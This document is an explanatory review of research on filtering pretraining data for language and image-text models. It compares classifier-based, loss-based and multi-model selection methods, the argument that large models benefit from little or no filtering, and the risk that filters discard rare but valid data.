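The loss filter beat both classifiers, but M3AE used the captions as well as the images, while the classifiers used only the images, so the advantage may not be due to loss alone. Still, the evidence that a classifier is better than a seed model's loss is weaker than the popularity of classifiers suggests, because most of the classifier's lead on language tasks could come from its seed set.

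### What a classifier selects

Nait Saada and colleagues studied what these classifiers do, using RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, as the pool. They tried several seed sets, including instructions, mathematical web pages and the questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test. They turned each document into an embedding of 384 numbers and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell seed documents from pool documents. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on different fractions of the ranking, always with enough text to avoid repetition.

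Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, but with the mathematical seed set, accuracy fell at the strictest cutoffs. This was probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

As the filter became stricter, the models' loss on the seed set first fell and then rose for every seed set except ARC-Easy itself. If the classifier were making its selections more like the seed set, the models should also have kept getting better at predicting seed text. With OpenOrca (instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-heavy web pages), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the seed set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

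The explanation is that an ideal classifier ranks a document by the ratio of its probability in the seed set to its probability in the pool, as a loss difference does. A document can therefore score well because it is common in the seed set or because it is rare in the pool. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of text | Share of seed | Share of pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General articles | 50% | 25% | 2 |
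| Worked explanations | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Exam questions | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Everything else | 0% | 70.5% | 0 |

A developer who keeps the top 29.5% of this pool removes everything unlike the seed, and a model trained on the rest should predict seed text better. If they keep only the top 4.5%, they get the explanations and exam questions but lose all the general articles, which make up half the seed set. The model then gets worse at predicting the seed set as a whole, though it may get better at answering exam questions.

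Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they split KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score and measured each model's loss on each part. As filtering became stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring parts and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring ones, so the classifier was in effect filtering the seed set as well as the pool.

They argue that this helps because a web crawl contains so much noise that seed documents resembling it are likely to be the worse ones. In support, they fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either the top tenth of KnowledgePile or the whole set, using the same number of tokens. Only the top tenth improved accuracy on ARC-Easy. The argument is less convincing for a seed set that is clean throughout, where a document may resemble the crawl just because it is written in an ordinary style.

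They also tested CRISP, a method that imitates the seed set directly. It groups the pool into thousands of clusters of similar documents and samples from each in proportion to its share of the seed set. With OpenOrca as the seed, models trained on CRISP's selection predicted the seed set better than models trained on the classifier's, but did worse on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy as both seed and benchmark, imitating the seed also improved benchmark accuracy. Imitation seems to work well when the seed shows exactly what the developer wants the model to do, and less well when it is a general collection of good text.

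This may also be a weakness of absolute-loss filters, because a seed model's loss depends only on how probable a text is under the seed distribution. Nothing in that loss would make a filter drop the general articles in the example. However, CRISP is designed to reproduce the seed set's proportions, whereas an absolute-loss filter selects the most predictable text first and can end up with a very different mix. Nait Saada and colleagues did not test an absolute-loss filter, so their result is only indirect evidence against it.

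### Does the score measure quality?

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a demanding test of whether one dataset is better than another. Train one model on the cleaner data and another on the dirtier data, then measure the loss of both on new examples of the dirtier data. In symbols, the cleaner dataset passes if

L(model trained on clean, dirty test data) ≤ L(model trained on dirty, dirty test data)

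With perfect training, the second model would always do at least as well, because it learned from the same kind of data as the test uses. But real training is limited, and cleaner data may teach a model general patterns more quickly. If the cleaner dataset passes the test, there is no reason to train on the dirtier one, even to predict more data like it.

They first tried this on text whose quality they controlled by shuffling the tokens in some fraction of the documents. A model trained on data with fewer shuffled documents generally predicted a dataset with more of them better than a model trained on that dataset did. The main exception was a model that had seen no shuffled documents. The pattern was much the same for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer could run the test with small models before a large training run.

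Classifier scores did not pass the test. Using OpenOrca as the seed, Nait Saada and colleagues divided the pool into bands by score and trained a model on each. Models trained on middling bands had lower losses on the top 5% than models trained on the top 5%, and the same was true of the bottom 30%. The researchers suggest that the middling bands may contain more varied text. They conclude that the score mostly measures similarity in style or subject, and that learning one style doesn't necessarily help a model predict another.

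The classifiers that failed this test still improved benchmark accuracy, but their failure is a reason not to treat their scores as a general measure of quality. Classifiers can also learn irrelevant features, such as length. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and a classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. Removing the shortest documents from the seed set did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the pool examples in the classifier's training data were about as short as the seed examples.

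A classifier's score can change with a page's style even when the content stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate how educational a page is from 0 to 5. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with the most robust classifier and from 1.17 to 1.60 with the least robust. At the usual cutoff of 3, the classifiers rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for roughly 5% to 7% of the pages.

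These classifiers were trained on ratings by large language models, so the experiment doesn't directly test a classifier trained to separate seed from pool. The rewriting may also have made some pages clearer. A seed model trained on Wikipedia would probably have the same weakness, since it predicts Wikipedia-style text best.

Human judgement may not be a better guide. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to rate about 500 documents for their usefulness in training. The filter that agreed best with these ratings used a language model to classify each page as useful or not, but it led to a benchmark score of only about 28.5. Several fastText classifiers agreed less well with the ratings but led to scores above 31. The fastText filters with the highest and lowest benchmark scores agreed with the ratings about equally well.

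Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad data, rather than by finding a small "golden" subset. This fits their finding that the selected text doesn't closely resemble the seed set, and it is similar to the modest argument for perplexity filtering. But it doesn't fully explain why accuracy in their experiments often kept improving at very strict cutoffs, since much looser cutoffs should already have removed the worst text.

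Li and colleagues' results fit it even less well. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 38.3 with no classifier, 38.7 with the top 20% of pages, 39.8 with the top 15% and 41.0 with the top 10%. Dropping the lowest-ranked 80% of the pool added only 0.4 points, and halving the remainder added another 2.3. These appear to be single runs on a pool already cleaned by rules, but they suggest that a classifier can also help by choosing among acceptable pages, especially when its seed set resembles the test tasks.

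### A good model can be a poor filter

Fang and colleagues found that a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well it filtered training data. They used many existing CLIP models to filter the same pool, then measured the accuracy of a new model trained on each selection. One model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP worked just as well as a filter.

The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues trained CLIP filters on 10 million captioned images, starting with only Conceptual 12M and replacing more and more of it with unfiltered web data. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as a small part of the training data was unfiltered. The data they selected was then only slightly better than the unfiltered pool.

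One plausible reason is that a filter trained partly on mismatched captions learns to treat them as normal. A seed model could have the same problem, because training on junk lowers its loss on similar junk. But the experiment measured how well images matched their captions, so it can't show how much contamination is acceptable in a language model's seed set.

Data Filtering Networks also compares training the final model directly on a large trusted set with using that set to train a filter. The trusted set was 357 million images with captions checked by people. A model trained on these images plus data filtered by OpenAI's CLIP reached 70.6% on ImageNet. When the images were used only to train a filter, a model trained on that filter's selection reached 72.9%. Its average score over the 38 tasks was also higher, at 61.2% compared with 59.6%. With a larger target model and a filter fine-tuned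 on further data, adding the trusted images to the filtered data made almost no difference.

### Labels from many models' losses

A classifier doesn't need a seed set if its developer can get examples of good and bad text some other way. In PreSelect, Shum and colleagues get them from the losses of several existing models, by looking for documents on which better models have lower losses. All models may predict a cookie notice about equally well, so their losses on it give little information about which is better. On a page that takes knowledge or reasoning to predict, the losses should rank the models in roughly the same order as benchmarks do.

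Shum and colleagues took six Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and ordered them from worst to best by their average score on 12 benchmarks. For each document, they calculated the loss per character of every model and then

S = (number of pairs in which the better model has the lower loss) / (N(N − 1)/2)

where N is the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, so a document on which 12 pairs are in the right order scores 0.8. The absolute size of the losses doesn't matter, which means that a document can score well whether it is easy or hard to predict.

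Running six large models over a whole crawl would take far too much compute. Shum and colleagues instead scored 900,000 documents from the 3,000 most common websites in the pool. They trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 of the best and 200,000 of the worst, then used it to filter the rest.

PreSelect scored 33.4 in the comparison where Li and colleagues' classifier scored 31.2. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens selected with PreSelect also did better than one trained on 300 billion unselected tokens. PreSelect beat the classifier again with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

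The method avoids relying on one trusted model, but the choice of models still matters. When Shum and colleagues used models from several families, the selected data was no better than a random sample. They attribute this to noise in the benchmark scores, because different models respond differently to the same prompt. With only Llama models, the ranking may partly reflect which documents are easier for larger models. The benchmarks also replace the seed set as the definition of what counts as good, and several resemble the tests Shum and colleagues used to evaluate the result.

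PreSelect had no rule favouring Wikipedia, but English Wikipedia made up 3.12% of the text it selected, compared with 0.36% of a random sample. The selection also contained more fan fiction and several times as much text from a large erotic story site. A filter trained to recognise encyclopedic writing would probably have ranked both low.

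## The case for filtering little or not at all

Filtering saves compute by discarding data. A developer with only enough compute to train on 1% of a crawl loses nothing by choosing that 1% carefully, since the rest would go unused anyway. But if the developer has enough compute to go through the whole crawl several times, filtering means the model never trains on the discarded pages and repeats the others more often. The benefit of a filter should therefore shrink as compute grows relative to data.

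*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes between training runs limited by compute, by data, and by model size. Most of the filters described so far showed their gains in runs limited by compute, with plenty of text to choose from. When Ankner and colleagues made text scarce, the benefit of their filter disappeared once the data had been repeated enough times. Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

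### Six versions of one small crawl

Mohri and colleagues lacked the resources to train on the whole 240-trillion-token pool that Li and colleagues had collected, so they took a random sample of about 670 million tokens. They made five filtered versions of the sample, using filters from Li and colleagues' pipeline.

| Version | What the filter keeps | Share of tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Everything | 100% | 670 million |
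| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters above and other rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | The RefinedWeb pages that a quality classifier rates highest, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

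They wanted to know how good a model each version could produce if compute were unlimited. For each dataset D, they looked for

L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes M and training lengths N

and approximated it by training many models of different sizes for different lengths of time. Across the whole study, the models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters.

Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on data from the four looser filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing in runs of up to 100 billion tokens. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave worse results at first but eventually better results than all five filtered versions, and this happened earlier in training for larger models. The best loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample.

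Mohri and colleagues measured loss on C4, a set of educational web pages and a set of synthetic texts. All three are much cleaner than raw web pages, on which loss would have favoured the unfiltered sample. The result was the same on each. Scores on three sets of benchmark questions were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

The strictest filter may have done badly only because 14 million tokens is so little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore tried it again with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the models were large enough and trained for long enough.

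However, nearly 72% of the sample failed the English filter, which is also one of the RefinedWeb rules. Text that isn't recognisably English therefore makes up about four-fifths of what those rules removed. The experiment may mostly show that foreign-language text helps a model predict English when English text is scarce. It is weaker evidence for keeping badly written English, which developers would more often want a loss-based filter to remove.

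### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues next added junk to the sample. Some was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight random letters. The rest came from other crawl pages whose words they had shuffled. At most, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was ordinary text.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the smallest models. At 330 million parameters, most of the models trained with extra shuffled pages overtook the model trained without them after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model with the most shuffled text, which was still improving when its training ended at 100 billion tokens. Random strings helped less, but their harm shrank as the models grew, and a small amount improved performance.

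Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. A shuffled page about tides, for example, still contains "moon" and "gravity". The benefit disappeared for the first token of a document, where no earlier text indicates whether the rest will be in order.

A seed model would probably give shuffled pages a very high loss, so an absolute-loss filter would remove them early. The shuffling experiment is therefore the closest Mohri and colleagues came to testing such a filter, and the larger models did better with the shuffled pages left in. But the sample was tiny, so any additional text was valuable. A developer with trillions of tokens of intact text would gain much less from shuffled pages.

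### Why a large model might absorb bad data

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process junk in components that don't interact with the ones it uses for good text, while a small model has no room to keep the two apart. They prove something similar for a much simpler model, a linear map of rank r, which can represent at most r independent patterns. The data comes from several tasks. Each task needs one pattern, and the inputs of different tasks don't overlap, so it is always possible to tell from an input which task it belongs to. The lowest average squared error the model can reach is

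σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

where the σ's are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest, and ρ is the number of patterns. A pattern is stronger if its task is more common in the data. The model learns the r strongest patterns and misses the others.

Suppose 60% of the data is junk, 30% is news articles and 10% is medical case reports, and their patterns are unrelated and otherwise equally strong. The squared strengths are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model of rank 2 learns the junk and the news but not the case reports. If the developer removes the junk, the same model can learn both kinds of real text. A model of rank 3 can learn all three patterns, so it gains nothing from the filter.

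The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that the model can tell the tasks apart. Random strings nearly meet the second condition because a model can recognise them after a few characters, but false statements that look like good text don't meet it. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often enough.

They analyse this case with a different model, which answers a question by taking a weighted vote among similar training examples. If a share p of the vote goes to the right answer, filtering lowers the loss by

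−log [p + (1 − p) × R]

where R is the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right ones that it keeps. Filtering helps only when R is below 1. For example, a filter that keeps 50% of the wrong examples and 90% of the right ones has an R of 0.56. This lowers the loss by 0.25 nats if the right answer started with half the vote, but by only 0.05 nats if it started with 90%.

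A filter based on a seed model's loss would probably keep fluent true statements and fluent false ones at similar rates, so R would be close to 1. The filter would remove little of the one kind of bad data that Mohri and colleagues expect to keep harming large models.

They believe such data is rare. They searched the crawl for documents that shared keywords with exam questions in four subjects, and asked the language model GPT5-mini whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In world religions, an average of 5.89 documents supported the answer and none contradicted it. Medical genetics had the worst ratio, with 2.80 in support and 0.23 against. The subjects had rare keywords, and the ratio could be worse for popular topics that attract misinformation, such as dieting.

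### The forecast for the full pool

Mohri and colleagues tested whether the result holds for larger pools by comparing samples of up to 10 billion tokens with their RefinedWeb versions. They measured how long a model had to train on the unfiltered text before it beat the best result a model of the same size reached on the filtered text.

A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through the 10-billion-token sample. The largest sample was 15 times as big as the smallest but took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while models with 80 million parameters never reached the same point on the largest sample.

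Mohri and colleagues then extrapolated to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens with two forecasts. In one, the model trains on 600 tokens per parameter. In the other, it makes four passes through the pool, a limit based on Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that repeated text loses much of its value after about four passes. In both forecasts, unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb near 10³⁰ operations.

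By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. The first forecast therefore implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the pool roughly 42 times, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model's ten passes through the largest sample took only about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the forecast extends the trend by a factor of more than a billion. *InfoLaw* (2026) also warns that conventional scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its training compute, become unreliable when developers select data by quality and repeat it. Mohri and colleagues fitted a different kind of curve, but their fit also relies on repeated data.

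Duplicates add to the uncertainty because they are rare in a small random sample of the web but common in the full pool. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a filtered dataset, but 83% when they built it from 20 times as many crawl files. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their conclusions. It is hard to say which side duplicates would favour, since quality filters tend to keep pages that have many copies.

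The forecast concerns training runs of 10³⁰ operations, far larger than current ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, this includes training after pretraining. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, but 10³⁰ is still 10,000 times Kaplan's figure. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of training runs with 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is still only a tenth of 10³⁰.

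Smaller pools need much less compute. Together, the results for the largest sample and the forecast imply that the compute required grows roughly with the square of the pool's size. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would be enough for a raw pool of two or three trillion tokens, about the size of one recent Common Crawl snapshot. Developers with that much compute usually have far more text. But for a language with little text on the web, not filtering may already be better, if the trend holds there.

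### Loosening the cutoff as compute grows

A developer who accepts the argument can still do some filtering. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best cutoff for CLIP models depends on how long they train. They ranked a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs using an existing CLIP model's score for how well each image matches its caption. They also tried a version of this score that ignores any text inside the image.

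One model was trained on the best-matched tenth of the pool of pairs, and another on the whole pool. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on filtered data was ahead by an average of 7.5 points across 18 tasks. The other model overtook it after about 450 million examples, when the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

Goyal and colleagues explain this with a formula for the error after training on n examples:

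error = a × nᵇ + d

Here a and d are constants, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. With each repetition, b moves closer to zero:

b after k repetitions = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. In the best tenth of the pool, b started at −0.18. In the fourth-best tenth, it started at −0.10. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than pairs from the fourth-best tenth that the model had not yet seen.

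The best cutoff for ImageNet accuracy, estimated from these curves, was the top 10% of the pool for up to 100 million training examples, the top 20% for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Even the loosest cutoff discards 70% of the pool, so the result supports adjusting the filter more than abandoning it.

The numbers may not carry over to language models. The number of image-caption comparisons a CLIP model can learn from grows with the square of the dataset's size. Goyal and colleagues note that with a pool ten times as large, the unfiltered model might take many more passes to catch up with the filtered one.

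Strict filtering can also do harm when data is plentiful. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) filtered Common Crawl with a fastText classifier trained to distinguish Reddit-linked pages from ordinary crawl pages. Gao ran stricter filters on more of the crawl to keep every training set at 40 gigabytes. The filters discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. The average accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter.

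Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it too strongly. Past some point, the filter selects pages that superficially resemble the seed set and discards good text of other kinds. Gao checked this by measuring how much of the remaining text resembled books. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then fell sharply.

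This problem depends on the seed set, and more compute wouldn't necessarily make it worse. With a better seed set, Li and colleagues' classifier still helped when it kept only 10% of the pages. Gao also mentions an earlier comparison in which Common Crawl filtered by perplexity did worse than the unfiltered crawl on some tasks.

### Repeating good text instead of adding worse text

Another way to deal with a shortage of filtered text is to repeat it. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through RefinedWeb, which is ten times as large and contains all of DCLM-Baseline. The repeated dataset gave better results across a wide range of compute budgets, but only after they increased the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise the data.

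The table shows how well 12.6-billion-parameter models did on 22 tasks after training on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. A model that made more passes over its data trained on fewer distinct tokens.

| Passes through the data | Standard weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

With doubled weight decay, a model could make five passes over the same text and do only about 0.01 worse than if it had trained on fresh text. Ten passes hurt performance more, but doubling the weight decay recovered over half of the drop.

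These results seem to contradict those of Mohri and colleagues, but the two studies differed in how much the models repeated data. Fang and colleagues trained the same amount on each dataset, enough for only one pass through the larger one. Mohri and colleagues kept training on both filtered and unfiltered text, so their models could also repeat the unfiltered text and learn more from it. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes through RefinedWeb will beat many passes through DCLM-Baseline.

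Recent work on repetition gives some support to each side. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) find that beyond some point, more repetition does harm and a larger model is a better use of compute, but also that strong weight decay reduces their measure of overfitting by about 70%. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), the best number of repetitions for high-quality text falls as models get larger if the total amount of training data is fixed, but rises if the data grows in proportion to the model, which is closer to how developers usually scale up.

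A developer can also use a quality score to decide how many copies of a document to include. Fang and colleagues tried this on a 280-billion-token sample of DCLM-Baseline that contained many duplicates. When better documents were given more copies, up to five, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2 on average, compared with 40.4 for each of two methods with a hard cutoff. The difference is small, but this approach lets a developer favour good text while discarding less of the rest.

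Even a developer with unlimited training compute may have a reason to filter, because larger models cost more to run after training. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added controlled amounts of noise to training data and found that cleaner data can substantially reduce the model size needed to reach a given loss. They also found that models tolerate moderate noise well. Since Mohri and colleagues' smallest models never recovered from unfiltered data, a developer who needs a small model has more reason to keep filtering.

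### Does this apply to loss-based filters?

None of the five filters that Mohri and colleagues tested used a reference model's loss. Four relied on rules or language detection, and the fifth added a quality classifier. The scarcity argument should still apply to any filter that discards most of the pool, including a strict loss-based one, but it applies much less to a filter that drops only the worst 5%. If large models can train on that 5% without harm, removing it helps them little, but they also lose little data.

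The argument is also weaker for methods such as RHO-LOSS that keep rescoring the data during training, because they can skip an example on one pass and still choose it on a later one.

The models in the study were dense, using all their parameters on every token. Mohri and colleagues say mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, may be less stable and need more careful data selection. They also did no post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so it is unknown whether unfiltered data would keep its advantage afterward. Synthetic text could make filtering worthwhile for longer by increasing the supply of good data.

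A direct test would repeat their experiment with a seed model's loss as the filter. The sample should be in one language and free of duplicates, so the test compares good and bad text rather than English and other languages. Researchers could keep the best-ranked 95%, 80%, 50% and 10% and train models of several sizes on each version until they stop improving. They would also need to train on versions with the same amount of text removed at random, to separate the effect of having less text from that of losing the worst text. Testing a loss-difference score at the same cutoffs would show whether the result depends on the kind of score.

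Mohri and colleagues' whole study took a little over 20,000 GPU-hours, so a small version of this test is affordable. If they are right, the best share of the data to keep should rise to 100% as models get larger and train for longer. If it levels off at 95%, and removing 5% at random doesn't help, then the worst-ranked text does lasting harm and light filtering is worthwhile even for large models.

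## Can loss tell rare but valid data from errors?

A developer who removes only the worst-ranked 5% of a pool still assumes that most of that 5% is bad. A seed model gives a high loss to both corrupted items and correct items of a kind that is rare in the seed set. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia may give the same perplexity to a page of garbled characters and a knowledgeable post on a beekeeping forum, and a filter that uses only this score will treat them alike.

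### Two causes of a high loss

Suppose a pool has 1,000 items: 900 ordinary ones, 50 errors and 50 valid items of rare kinds. The seed model predicts the ordinary items well and the other 100 badly. A cutoff that removes the 10% with the highest loss then removes every error and every rare item. The error rate falls from 5% to zero, but the target model is trained on no examples of the rare kinds.

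A looser cutoff does better only if the errors tend to have higher losses than the rare items:

| Cutoff | Errors removed | Rare valid items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5%, errors and rare items evenly mixed | 25 | 25 |
| Worst 5%, errors mostly ranked worse | 40 | 10 |
| Worst 10%, in either case | 50 | 50 |

Among items with a high loss s, the number of errors for each rare valid item is

(all errors / all rare valid items) × f_error(s) / f_rare(s)

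where f_error(s) and f_rare(s) are how often errors and rare items have that loss. The first factor depends on the pool. If it held 10 errors and 90 rare items, the 10% cutoff would delete nine valid items for each error. Only the second factor depends on the seed model, and if the two kinds of item have the same spread of losses, it equals 1 everywhere and no cutoff helps.

Subtracting a general model's loss doesn't reliably separate rare but valid data from errors. In the earlier invented example, it ranked a valid story in dialect below random strings. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiment, however, real broken characters did score worst.

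### What filters have thrown out

Wenzek and colleagues found valid text in the high-perplexity tail of their web crawl, which they scored with seed models trained on Wikipedia. The tail contained blog comments written the way people talk and jargon-filled posts from very specialised forums. Both used vocabulary very different from Wikipedia's. They didn't report how much of the tail was text like this, so deleting the tail could remove a little valid text or a lot.

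Ankner and colleagues measured how filtering changed the mix of sources, although they trained their reference model on a random part of the pool rather than on a trusted seed. The Pile combines 22 sources, and general web scrapes make up only about 16% of it. The best filter for this dataset kept the half with the highest perplexity. It nearly doubled the shares of two collections of web pages, while the shares of PubMed Central (medical papers), ArXiv (scientific papers) and GitHub (code) each fell by at least a factor of three. This is surprising because one might expect a filter that keeps high-perplexity text to favour specialised sources.

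The filter kept half of the data, so a source whose share doubled must have kept all its text, while one whose share fell by a factor of three kept only about a sixth. It removed papers and code because they were too easy to predict, perhaps because both contain many standard phrases and repeated names. Losing so much code may explain the 3-billion-parameter model's drop on symbolic problems, but Ankner and colleagues left the effect on related tasks to future work.

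Specialised text can therefore fall at either end of the loss ranking. A model trained on Wikipedia would probably give the same code a high loss, so a developer who kept only low-loss text would discard it.

### Why a model needs rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that rare kinds of data together matter a great deal to the finished model, so losing rare text could hurt the model even if each kind has little effect alone.

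Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the learner doesn't know in advance how common each one is. It also may not be able to predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from it. In any dataset, some subpopulations appear exactly once, and the learner can get similar cases right only by memorising that example's label.

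Feldman defines how far a model memorises an example as

P(correct on the example after training on all the data) − P(correct on the example after training on the rest)

Memorising a single example is worthwhile if its subpopulation makes up around 1/n of all data, where n is the size of the dataset, because doing so reduces the overall error by on the order of 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the example has almost no benefit. But one example isn't enough to tell which case applies, so the model has to memorise useless outliers to benefit from the useful ones.

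Wrong labels cause the same difficulty. A mislabelled image can be identified by comparing its label with those of many similar images, but if the dataset has no similar images, nothing in the data shows the mistake. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, likewise describes mislabelled samples as statistically indistinguishable at training time from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

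Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

where τ depends on the size of the dataset and on how the frequencies of the subpopulations are distributed. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the second most common subpopulation is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A model that doesn't fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

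The bound applies to any way of turning a dataset into a model, including filtering the dataset first and training on what remains. Filtering out one-off examples therefore reduces accuracy as much as failing to fit them does.

When some labels may be wrong, the harm from dropping an item is multiplied by the probability that its observed label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. In the invented pool, half of the high-loss items are correct. If there are ten possible labels and the mistakes are spread evenly, the observed label has a 50% chance of being right and each alternative has about a 6% chance. The difference is 44 percentage points, so under the theory it is still better to keep a one-off example whose label is as likely to be wrong as right.

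This reasoning suits labelled images better than web pages, where an error is often junk that takes up training time and resembles nothing the model will need. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets, and that memorising many errors may make a model worse. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine rare features.

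### Testing the theory on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for these effects in real image collections. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. Measuring memorisation directly would have taken millions of training runs, because each image would have to be left out separately many times.

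About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random 32%.

Feldman and Zhang also searched for memorised training images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. The two images in a pair usually looked alike, as expected if the model had learned a rare subpopulation from one example.

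These results bear on loss-based filters because models usually get a memorised image wrong unless they have trained on it, so a reference model that had never seen the image would usually give it a high loss. The most memorised images were a mix of atypical and mislabelled ones, and removing them all did more harm than removing images at random. But the difference was only 0.8 points, on a dataset that people had already curated. The result could be reversed on a dataset with as many errors as a raw web crawl.

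### When the model can't store everything

Feldman's bound compares a model with the best possible algorithm, which has no limit on storage. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when there are more facts than a language model can store, the model recalls fewer than it could hold, and that this shortfall is larger when some facts appear far more often than others.

Their remedy is to select data by training loss alone, limiting the number of facts and evening out how often each appears. They trained a 110-million-parameter model on a version of Wikipedia with the facts marked. With selection, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as with standard training. That matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset.

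According to the lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts the model can't learn and emphasizes rarer ones that it can, so the result may not contradict the case for keeping the tail, even though removing data helped the model remember more. A seed model's loss is a poor guide to either kind of fact because it indicates what is unfamiliar to the seed model, while Ye and colleagues need to know what the target model is failing to learn. Their experiment also doesn't show that loss can separate errors from rare facts, because their pool was Wikipedia, which has few errors compared with a web crawl.

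The best amount of rare data to keep probably depends on the target model's size. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a larger model can learn part of the data distribution that a smaller one fails to learn even with unlimited data. A rare fact that a small model can't learn may therefore be worth keeping in a large model's training data.

### Filters that remove whole classes

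Vision researchers can more easily check whether a filter removes particular kinds of data, because each image has a class label. The studies described here scored images with models trained on the dataset being filtered, not on a trusted seed.

Sorscher and colleagues measured how filtering affected the balance among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For every pair of classes, they divided the number of images left in the smaller class by the number left in the larger one, then averaged the results. Filtering by any score they tried made the classes less balanced, whether they removed the easy images or the hard ones, while random removal did not. In many classes, nearly all the images had low scores, and in others nearly all had high scores, so any cutoff removed a much larger share of some classes than of others.

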